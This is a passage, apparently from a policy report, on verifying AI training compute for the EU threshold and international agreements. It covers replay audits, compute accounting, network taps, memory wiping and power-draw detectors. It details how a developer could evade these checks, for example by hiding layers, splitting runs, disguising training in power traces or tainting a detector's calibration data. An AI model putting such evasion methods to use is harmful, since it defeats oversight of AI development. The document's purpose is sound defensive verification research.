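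For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier counts only the experts that each token used. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them per token, so its matrix operations take roughly 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, instead of the 6 × 10^12 they would take if every token used all the weights.

Developers may also change the batch size during a run, so the verifier should add up the tokens recorded for each step. If the first 100,000 steps of the Llama run had used 8 million tokens each, counting 16 million for each would overstate the total by about 5%.

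### Operations needed, operations executed and chip-hours

Chips often execute more operations than training the model requires. The backward pass uses values that the forward pass computed in every layer. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and recompute them. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises $6ND$ to $8ND$. For Llama 3.1 405B, the total would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

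A bit-exact replay confirms only the operations that lead from one checkpoint to the next. It can't show whether the original run stored values or recomputed them, because the bits are the same either way. It also can't show whether the prover executed a step once or repeated it after a crash.

Chip-hours measure what the developer paid for. If the Llama run took 67 days on 16,384 chips, as estimated earlier, it used about 26 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have executed 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and the training run needed 40% of that. The rest would have been lost to recomputation, downtime and chips waiting for each other.

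The distinction matters when a developer estimates compute from its hardware. If the operations a run needs amount to 40% of the chips' peak, and the run recomputes all its activations, counters on the chips would show about 53%. Using that figure as the utilisation would overstate the needed operations by a third.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. A large gap between the two would be a reason to investigate. For example, a developer that reported the true chip-hours for the Llama run but declared only 4 trillion tokens would appear to have used about 10% of the chips' capacity. But a developer willing to lie about tokens can also lie about chip-hours, so this check works best when a cloud company or another independent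 party supplies the hardware figures.

### What the EU threshold counts

Rules could limit any of these quantities. Shavit designed his scheme to work with limits on either training compute or chip-hours. Chip-hours are easier to check, but a developer that uses its chips more efficiently gets more training out of the same allowance. The EU threshold uses FLOP, and the Commission's guidelines come closest to counting needed operations, plus some work done before the final run:

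| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training steps, at any numerical precision | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training any earlier weights that the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Recomputing values to save memory | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | Not required |
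| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not required |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Not required |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Not required |

The guidelines don't mention failed training runs. Their general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from new random weights, only the lessons from the failed run carry over, so the exemption for exploratory research probably covers that run. If the developer instead resumes from a checkpoint of the failed run, the steps up to that checkpoint shaped the final weights and should count. The failed run's later steps probably shouldn't count, although a total of chip-hours would still include them.

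### The cost of an audit

At the 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, replaying 100 steps of the Llama run takes about 2,700 chip-hours, or about 0.01% of the run. At the $2 per chip-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, one such segment would cost $5,400 to replay and 230 would cost about $1.2 million, compared with roughly $53 million for the whole run.

Storage could cost far more than the replays. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 100 copies of the 16-bit weights, about 81 terabytes, would cost about $50,000 a year. At the same price, keeping a full 4.9-terabyte checkpoint every 100 steps would cost about $30 million a year. That price is for fast storage, and slower archives should be cheaper.

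If training is bit-exact, the prover can avoid most of this storage. It can publish a hash every 100 steps but keep a full checkpoint only every 1,000, which cuts the storage cost to about $3 million a year. When the verifier picks a segment, the prover recreates its starting checkpoint from the last one it kept, and the published hash shows whether the result is correct. Recreating the checkpoint takes 450 extra steps on average. For 230 segments, the extra work would cost the prover about $5.6 million.

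### Claiming too much or too little

A prover whose run is near a threshold has a reason to understate its compute. A prover that is hiding a second project may want to overstate the declared run's compute, so that the run seems to account for all of the prover's chip time.

Replays catch some overstatement of compute, because invented segments won't match. But a program can perform useless multiplications, discard the results and still replay perfectly. The prover can also claim that its chips ran more slowly than they did. If they ran at 40% of capacity but the prover claims 30%, the Llama run would appear to take 89 days instead of 67. The prover could use the other 22 days to train a secret model with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

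To catch this, the verifier has to leave out operations that don't affect the weights and compare the claimed speed with what the same hardware can achieve. Estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

These checks don't detect understated compute, because the missing work isn't in the transcript. The verifier instead has to look for signs that the real model, dataset or run was larger than declared.

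### Four ways to understate compute

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a scheme and analyse four ways to understate compute under it. The prover makes the commitments described earlier and also publishes hashes of values from every layer at each step. A device controlled by the auditor records the traffic between machines.

The prover could understate its compute by declaring a narrower model than it trained. Halving every declared width would cut the apparent compute to roughly a quarter. But a Merkle tree over the weights records each weight's position. If a matrix has 16,384 columns, the weight in row 10, column 5 is at position 163,845, counting from zero. If the prover declared 8,192 columns, the verifier expects that weight at position 81,925, and the prover can't produce a valid path for it there. The authors conclude that opening one weight is enough to check the declared width.

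This assumes that the prover committed to its real starting weights. It could instead commit to a smaller decoy model, but training the decoy wouldn't produce the real model's later checkpoints. In an ordinary replay, the verifier loads the whole checkpoint and can read the size of each matrix.

The prover could also hide layers. To bring the Llama run below 10^25 FLOP, it would have to declare only about 31 of the 126 layers. The committed chain of values would then end at layer 31, although the real model computed its loss from layer 126. The gradient entering layer 31 would be wrong too, because in the real run it had first passed back through the 95 layers above. The network device might also record more traffic than the declared run would produce. Any one of these discrepancies would expose the prover.

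A third possibility is that the prover trains on more data than it declares. Suppose it uses $\alpha$ times as much, in steps of equal size, so that only $1/\alpha$ of the steps use declared data. The verifier picks a step at random and asks the prover to show that the batch belongs to the committed dataset. The prover can do so with probability $1/\alpha$, and it passes $Q$ independent checks with probability $(1/\alpha)^Q$. The chance of catching it is therefore

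$$P = 1-\alpha^{-Q}$$

If the prover doubled the data, seven checks catch it with probability $1 - 1/128$, or about 99.2%.

| Real data compared with declared data | Checks needed for 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 3.9 times (15.6 trillion tokens declared as 4 trillion) | 4 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.3 times | 18 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |

Given the Commission's 30% margin, an EU regulator would have little reason to look for anything smaller than the 1.3-fold case.

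This calculation assumes that the verifier can pick from all the steps that took place. If the prover leaves the extra steps out of its transcript, every remaining batch will pass. The verifier then has to find the gap, which may affect only one segment in thousands. If the prover instead hides the extra data by making every batch larger than declared, every segment is false, and replaying any one of them is enough to detect it.

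The compute total depends on the number of training steps, so the auditor checks the number in the transcript against an independent count from the network device. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is too big to train on one machine, and machines that train a model together normally exchange data at every step, which lets the device count the steps. The count would be too low for methods in which sites train separately for many steps before exchanging results. Devices that copy network traffic are already on sale, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list creating an open design that can hash the traffic at full speed as an unsolved problem.

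The preprint estimates that a basic set of compute checks would cost $15,000–25,000 for a run of this size, compared with $7–14 million for proving 500 to 1,000 whole steps. Both estimates are for zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the model secret. Each proof would also add the step's FLOP to a running total and show that the total was still below a limit the prover had declared in advance. According to the preprint, nobody has yet demonstrated such a proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use.

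### Compute inherited from earlier runs

None of these checks shows how much compute went into the starting weights. The opening proof from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues shows that the first step used the weights the prover committed to, but not that those weights were random. The researchers say their method for proving where the weights came from isn't ready to use.

A quick way to check that the starting weights are untrained is to measure their loss on ordinary text. A model that gives each of 128,256 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.8$, and an untrained model should be near this. However, a prover could keep the trained layers and replace only the output matrix with random numbers. The loss would then look like that of an untrained model, even though the weights retained the results of most of the earlier compute. In a stronger test, which Choi and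 colleagues' protocol uses, the verifier regenerates the starting weights from a seed that the prover couldn't choose freely.

A prover could also report one long run as several short ones. Suppose it trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, continues with another 3 × 10^24, and then adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Each part is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and could replay perfectly, but the final model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

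The verifier can prevent this by accepting starting weights only if it can regenerate them from a seed or if their hash matches the final checkpoint of a run it has already counted. Looking for similar weights among the prover's other models wouldn't be enough, because the prover could rearrange the 53,248 internal units of each feed-forward block, which leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged but makes the weights look very different.

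Each training step behind a merged model should also be counted only once. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains four versions of it further with 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights, the merged model took 10^25 FLOP in total. Adding up the four versions' full histories would give 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would count the base model four times. The guidelines don't work through such a case, but counting each step once seems the most sensible reading of them.

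Erben and colleagues point out that some developers may move towards continuous training, with no clear start or end. They suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to training that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period. A verifier could still add up the compute used to reach any checkpoint by tracing that checkpoint's history back to randomly initialized weights.

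Adding up the compute is harder if the starting weights came from another company. An open-weight model may have no transcript, so the verifier would have to rely on a published estimate. The one-third rule for companies that modify a model also depends on the original model's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the guidelines set fallback thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate that figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, more than the EU threshold for a whole model, and still not count as a provider under this rule.

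### Learning from another model

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger parent. Suppose a parent with 405 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 70 billion parameters trains on them:

| Part of the work | Compute | Does it count for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Generating the tokens, at $2N$ each | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes, unless the data are public |
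| Training the student, at $6N$ per token | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

If the developer keeps the data private, the student's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it publishes the data, the total falls to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although the student's weights are identical.

How much of this a replay reveals depends on when the parent runs. If the parent scores each batch during the student's training, the verifier has to run it to reproduce the step and can count its operations. If the parent writes the text beforehand, the transcript contains only ordinary-looking tokens, and the replay will match even if the developer falsely claims that people wrote them.

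Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could expose a model distilled from an undeclared one, or a run that started from trained weights. But better data and more efficient algorithms also improve performance, so an unusually good result can't show that the developer understated its compute.

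## Detecting computation that was never declared

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. A regulator could not check that claim by replay, because a pause leaves nothing to re-run. Even if replays of every run from before and after the pause matched bit for bit, the regulator would still not know what the chips did in between. Evidence that the chips were busy wouldn't disprove the claim either, since the pause covered only one kind of training.

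The same problem arises whenever a prover claims not to have done something. A chip recorded as idle may be training a model, and a chip missing from the records could be doing anything. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier check both that declared work explains what the known chips were doing and that the prover has no large hidden collection of other chips.

### Accounting for the chips' time

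The method for known chips is compute accounting. The verifier lists all the prover's chips, works out how much they could have computed in a given period, subtracts the declared work that it has verified, and asks what the prover could have done with the remainder.

Suppose the prover has 100,000 H100s, and both sides agree that these sustain 40% of their peak speed, or about 400 trillion operations a second. In 30 days they could do

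$$100{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

If verified work accounts for 90% of what the chips could have done, about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is left over. The prover might attribute that to repairs and idle time. But if the estimate of the chips' capacity could be off by 5% in either direction, the true remainder could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier can't tell whether it exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

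Even if the declared work appears to account for all the compute used, the 5% error could hide 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation a month, which would add up to 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

| Period | Unexplained FLOP with a 5% error | Unexplained FLOP with a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

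The EU's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but the amount of computation that fits within a 5% error grows with the number of chips. With a million chips, the error would leave room for 10^25 FLOP in under six days. With 100,000 chips, it would take nearly eight years to leave room for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Accounting with a 5% error could therefore catch a secret frontier run but could not enforce the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues similarly expect methods that observe chips from outside to suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share of computation, probably in the early years of an agreement.

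Working out what the chips could have done is difficult, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues suggest three approaches:

- The verifier assumes that the prover ran its declared work efficiently, and calculates how many chip-hours that work should have taken.
- The verifier estimates the number of executed operations from power and other measurements, and limits how many the prover may execute for each operation that the work needed.
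- The verifier checks that the chips' power use and other physical signs look like those of the declared work, hour by hour.

An honest prover can look guilty if the verifier assumes its chips ran more efficiently than they did. The Llama 3.1 405B run took about 26 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier thought 50% was achievable, it would expect the declared work to take only 21 million chip-hours. The other 5 million, at 50% utilisation, would be enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the prover reach the assumed efficiency, though this would give a rival technical assistance.

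### Chips that are not on the list

None of this covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about. About 800 H100s at 40% utilisation could do 10^25 FLOP in a year.

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that covert sites may be hard to find, that distributed training could split a run across many small sites, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A more technical method would check a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers around the world. The response times would limit how far the chip could be from each server, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake its location.

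Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They also suggest tamper-resistant servers that refuse to run forbidden work, so that the prover would gain little by hiding them. Chips already in use are a problem for both ideas, as they are for Shavit's registry.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each could check both declared and undeclared work without the others.

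| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | A state might break the security, and replacing insecure chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips |
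| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use show activity that replayed workloads don't explain | Imprecise, with several unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The violators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers or reveal something by accident | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

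Replay is used mostly in the analogue-sensor layer. The sensors measure activity but don't show what work caused it, so the verifier has to replay the declared work to check whether it accounts for the readings.

Several layers of verification help only if together they cover every way of cheating. A prover that can't misuse its declared data centres may build a secret one, which power meters in the declared buildings won't detect. The chance of catching a cheating prover therefore depends on the part of the system that is easiest to evade.

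The layers that rely on people need the least new technology, and large projects involve many possible witnesses. Public credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. However, a secret project could use a much smaller and more carefully chosen group, and automating AI research would reduce the number further.

Security features in chips could give the most precise records but may be the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues cite repeated failures in existing products, one of which a graduate student broke with a laptop. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this expense because engineers can add them to existing data centres.

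### Re-execution with constraints

The compute accounts are only as reliable as the declarations in them, because someone could declare a false workload to explain compute that a secret one used. Baker and colleagues therefore combine partial re-execution, which replays random parts of a workload, with constraints that rule out false declarations.

In Choi and colleagues' terms, the replays test faithfulness (the declared workload produces the claimed results), and the constraints are meant to ensure uniqueness (the prover had no practical way to produce the declaration except by running the workload). For example, a prover could run a workload of 10^24 FLOP once and declare it eleven times under different names. Each declaration would be faithful and replay perfectly, but none would be unique, and ten of them would hide 10^25 FLOP of other work.

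The constraints include those from Choi and colleagues' protocol, such as starting weights and a data order that the prover can't choose freely. Baker and colleagues add several others:

| Constraint | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| Values inside the model must match, as well as its outputs | Predicting the answers without running the model |
| Results must match values that a network tap or secure chip recorded at the time | Inventing a workload afterwards |
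| Results must depend on a number that the verifier supplies during the work | Reusing results from an earlier run |
| Changing the weights or data must have the expected effect | Disguising a different program as training |
| Near-identical workloads must be rare | Declaring the same work many times |
| A model used for inference must have a declared training history | Using a secretly trained model |

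The verifier can also restrict the form of the training program. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring every update to look like

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \ldots, g_i)$$

where $W_i$ is the weights after $i$ updates, $g_i$ is the gradient the program computes for the next one, and $u$ is a short, simple function. This covers the plain optimiser described earlier, Adam and similar methods. The verifier runs the loop itself, keeps the prover's functions isolated from one another, and checks the gradients with a different program. A prover could then no longer submit "training" code that simply copies finished weights from a file, although it might still hide something in the code that computes the loss.

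Accounting for chip-hours also supports the replays, because forging a convincing transcript may take a lot of compute, and a prover has little to spare if nearly all its chip-hours are accounted for. But this works only if the verifier can already trust most of the accounts, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints would be enough to rule out every false declaration. They think it would be especially hard to detect useless operations that pad out a program.

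### Work that isn't AI

Data centres also use AI chips for physics simulations, drug discovery and other scientific work. The verifier can replay such programs if they save their state regularly. If a program scores millions of possible drugs, the verifier could recalculate a random sample of the scores.

It is harder to show that a scientific program is a plausible use of the chips than that a training run is. Many of the tests for training rely on features that a weather simulation doesn't have, such as random starting weights, gradients and memory of recent data. A verifier may also know how fast a language model should train but have no good estimate for an unusual simulation. A prover could exploit this by claiming that the simulation runs slower than it does and using the spare time for other computation.

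Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move the work to ordinary processors, use a neural network for the task instead, or let inspectors see the whole program if it isn't sensitive. They also suggest that the verifier could develop a special test or classify the program from its code and data movement. Some work, such as cryptocurrency mining, is easy to check because its results prove that somebody did the computation. An AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations would deserve a closer look, even if a sample of them replayed correctly.

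### Network taps

Network taps can provide a record that doesn't come from the prover. When many chips train a model together, they must exchange gradients or other intermediate values, so a copy of this traffic could reveal work missing from the declarations. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps can be installed inside a data centre or at its connection to the outside world, including in existing facilities.

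A tap between individual chips would capture the most data, but these connections carry terabytes a second and often use proprietary technology. Connections between servers are slower and more standardised, but according to Baker and colleagues, a tap there might still have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It would have to keep only random samples or process the data immediately. Baker and colleagues say that using such traffic to verify that a cluster ran only its declared program is an unsolved problem.

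*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement: a device at the data centre's outside connection hashes and timestamps all traffic, and the prover must later show that declared workloads account for that traffic. A later version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), acknowledges that this doesn't directly prevent secret work inside the building. It mainly makes the results harder to get out.

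Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could make large-scale training impractical, and nobody would need to examine the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but very slow external ones. A limit of one megabyte a second would let a group send out 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, but sending one 1.62-terabyte gradient for a 405-billion-parameter model would take nearly 19 days. A group of 128 H100s could train on its own, but would need about six years to do 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising and think it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would have to be tight enough to stop training methods that exchange data rarely or compress it heavily.

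### Checking what is in memory

Training a large model requires enough memory to hold it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could fill most of a cluster's memory with random data, then ask for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so if the cluster returns all of it, little memory remains for an undeclared model.

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. At 100 gigabytes a second, filling it with data would take about 6.4 seconds. The verifier would also have to check the network and the server's other storage, because the server could store the data elsewhere or keep a hidden model on disk until the check ended.

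During a complete pause, the verifier could keep the memory full and check it at random times. Memory checks would have to fit around permitted work in a partial pause like OpenAI's. A MIRI working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, combines memory wiping with network taps, repeated computation and resource accounting, and links to a first test of memory wiping by Amodo Design.

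### What power readings can show

Every operation uses energy, but power meter readings are hard to convert into an amount of compute. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, the voltage and how far the data have to move, all of which the prover controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a prover could hide this way. Suppose the declared work consists of 100 units, and each could plausibly take between 8 and 10 joules. The prover runs them at 8 joules, for a total of 800, but a reading of 1,000 would also look honest. If hidden work takes 5 joules a unit, the spare 200 joules are enough for 40 units. More generally, the energy reading leaves room for

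$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where $C$ is a number of operations, $r$ is an energy per operation and $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about energy used for cooling, idling and other overheads.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, but more of it fits if it uses lower precision. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If declared 16-bit work takes up half the chip's capacity, the other half is enough for as many 8-bit operations as the 16-bit operations the chip could do at full capacity in the same period.

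Measurements on A100s gave an upper limit on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's full declared-format capacity. This figure combines the worst case for each uncertain quantity, and there may be no real schedule that achieves all of them at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity while using the expected energy. With all the restrictions they considered, such as re-running the declared work at the observed operating point, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times capacity.

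For 100,000 A100s over 30 days, 0.059 corresponds to about 4.8 × 10^24 operations and 0.41 to about 3.3 × 10^25. At 40% utilisation, 0.059 of the chips' peak capacity is about 15% of the work they actually did, so the earlier example was optimistic in assuming an error of 5% of actual work. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work ran, which a replay can confirm but a power meter can't.

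### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work on one H200 with 97% accuracy, including on model families their classifier hadn't been trained on. But when a simulated prover disguised the training, the detection rate fell to 48–88% in some cases. A second test for individual weight updates raised it to at least 98%.

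In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead taught a program to recognise declared inference and idling, and to flag anything that looked different. He recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from one H200 GPU while it was running a small language model, training, or sitting idle. The program caught at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, even when the training was disguised. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, usually within about three seconds.

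The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would need a much lower rate or a quick way to dismiss most alarms.

The method also depends on complete and honest example recordings. If the examples leave out a permitted type of work, the program may raise constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. If the prover secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to accept training and then miss it without any warning. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training. Kimpson did not test a prover that adjusts its disguise to defeat the program.

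A meter for the whole building would need far less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rise and fall in power as training steps repeat, about 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. However, power-delivery equipment can suppress this signal before it reaches the meter.

### Work hidden inside declared work

A prover might also do extra work while running a declared program, for instance by processing inputs it doesn't report. The accounts would show the chip as busy with a legitimate job.

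Approximate replay leaves some room for undeclared computation because the verifier has to accept small differences. A prover could change its software to run faster, use the time saved for other work, and blame the differences on rounding. Cankaya argues that bit-exact replay of inference removes this excuse. Undeclared changes to the software or batch size often change the rounding, so they can cause a mismatch.

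A match still doesn't prove that nothing else ran. Cankaya's tests showed that some changes in batch size leave the results identical, and a separate program need not affect the declared results. Batch-invariant kernels, which make exact replay easier, would also remove batch size as a clue. Exact replay makes it harder to disguise altered work, but the verifier must also compare the time and energy the work took with what it should have needed.

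### How soon this could work

Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research before anyone could use them. They were more optimistic about one type of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors or restricts it. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years, then add it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists much of the necessary software as still to be developed, including about four person-years of work on tools that translate chip programs into descriptions a verifier can check.

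The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues for rules on data-centre computation depends on special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust, but not on speculative advances in technology. They reach this estimate even though they assume developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier would have to cover those sites too.

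The state of the technology in late 2026 varies considerably:

| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Partial re-execution | Exact replays of small training runs, and tests for some false transcripts | Constraints that reliably rule out false workloads |
| Network taps | Commercial devices that copy traffic, and designs for secure versions | A secure system that can show a cluster ran only declared work |
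| Memory checks | Proposed protocols and a first wiping test | Evidence that they work across a large, hostile data centre |
| Power readings | Experiments on A100s and single H200s | Tests on large clusters against a prover that adapts |
| Security features in chips | Limited certificates of what a chip ran, and pilot projects for confidential model tests | Protection against a state that controls the chips |

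Moving from experiments to full coverage would also require large-scale manufacturing. Baker and colleagues estimate that small error margins could require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Until such equipment is ready, a verifier checking a pause would have to rely mainly on inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

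## Who runs the replay, and what they get to see

A replay exposes the developer's secret data, code and weights. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama run, a 100-step segment contains about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the training data. Replaying 230 segments would expose about 2.4% of it. But every segment starts with a complete copy of the model, and a copy from late in training is almost as valuable as the finished model. Between rival states, this could defeat the purpose of an agreement, because a state that had promised to limit its own training could get the other side's best model through an inspection.

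The two sides can reduce this exposure in three main ways. They can run the replay on a cluster they both trust, they can each run it and let a referee settle disagreements, or the prover can run it alone and give the verifier a mathematical proof of the result. Secure chips might make a replay unnecessary.

| Arrangement | What both sides have to trust | What the verifier learns | Main cost | What exists |
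|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted cluster | The cluster's chips, software and guards | Hashes, and whether each check passed | A separate cluster for replays | Designs, and a pilot under construction |
| Two parties and a referee | At least one of the two parties | Everything, if the verifier is one of them | Doing the work at least twice | Software for small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, a public checking program and a network monitor | Hashes, the number of layers and the model's rough size | Slower training, plus the proofs | A design, with some of its parts measured |
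| Attested chips | The chips and their makers | A signed statement of what ran | Secure chips throughout the data centre | Commercial products that a state might defeat |

### A cluster that both sides trust

In Shavit's design, the prover first gives the verifier only hashes of its settings, data and checkpoints. It may also have to disclose the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, so that the verifier can pick out unusually large changes. The verifier chooses some segments and enters their hashes into the trusted cluster. The prover then loads the actual files, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes, replays the segments, and reports only "pass" or "fail".

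The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so it can't send the prover's files to anyone or keep them. Without permanent storage, it would need at least the 81 H100s calculated earlier to hold the checkpoint and gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model. A useful cluster would be much larger, since even 1,024 H100s would take about 25 days to replay 230 segments. At $30,000 each, those 1,024 chips would cost about $31 million. Shavit suggests that a separate cluster for each type of chip may be useful, to avoid compatibility problems.

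A pass-or-fail result reveals very little. The results of 230 checks contain at most 230 bits of information, while a 16-bit copy of the weights contains about 6.5 trillion. The prover would still have to inspect the verifier's checking program, because it could leak more, for example by varying how long each check takes.

However, a "fail" also gives the verifier very little information, because the cause might be fraud or a faulty chip, and finding out which may require the prover to disclose more. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, recommends that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that ends in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

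The prover might worry that the cluster hides a transmitter or that its guards work for the verifier, and the verifier might worry about a backdoor that makes every check pass. The cluster also has to run the prover's training code, which could attack the checking program. Shavit proposes that a neutral third party run the cluster or, if there isn't one, that both sides oversee it together. But guards can't see inside an advanced chip, and Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to prove that nobody sabotaged one during manufacture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built.

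The scheme in Cankaya's draft is meant to work without chips that both sides trust. Evidence stays at the prover's site, where the replay runs in an isolated room. Fast chips do the heavy computation, while small, simple devices handle hashing and comparisons and control what leaves the room. Each side relies only on devices made in its own country, and the devices check one another's results. The prover receives a copy of everything the verifier's network monitors send out, so it can confirm that they send only the agreed hashes. Both sides still have to guard the site and inspect the wiring.

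The draft aims for a system that uses existing parts, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya doesn't claim to have shown that this is possible, and published the draft partly to attract criticism. One reader of the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that both sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips, because a government could build data centres the verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but treated this as a separate and mostly political problem.

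If each side also insisted on replaying the work on its own country's AI chips, the results would have to match across different chip designs. The methods described earlier make this possible, but they slow the replay and sometimes the original training.

According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a first pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and Lucid Computing runs a testbed for trying to defeat verification methods. DiFR is the statistical test for generated text described earlier, so the pilot's results will apply more directly to inference than to training.

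### Finding the first step that differs

Suppose a verifier replays 1,024 steps and gets different weights from the prover's, and each side blames the other. If both sides have hashed the weights after every step, a referee can settle the dispute with the halving search described earlier. For results that first differ at step 700, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Hashes compared after step | Result | Remaining range |
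|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

Ten rounds are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. Both sides began step 700 with the same weights and finished it with different ones, so at least one of them made an error in that step. The referee has to recompute only that step.

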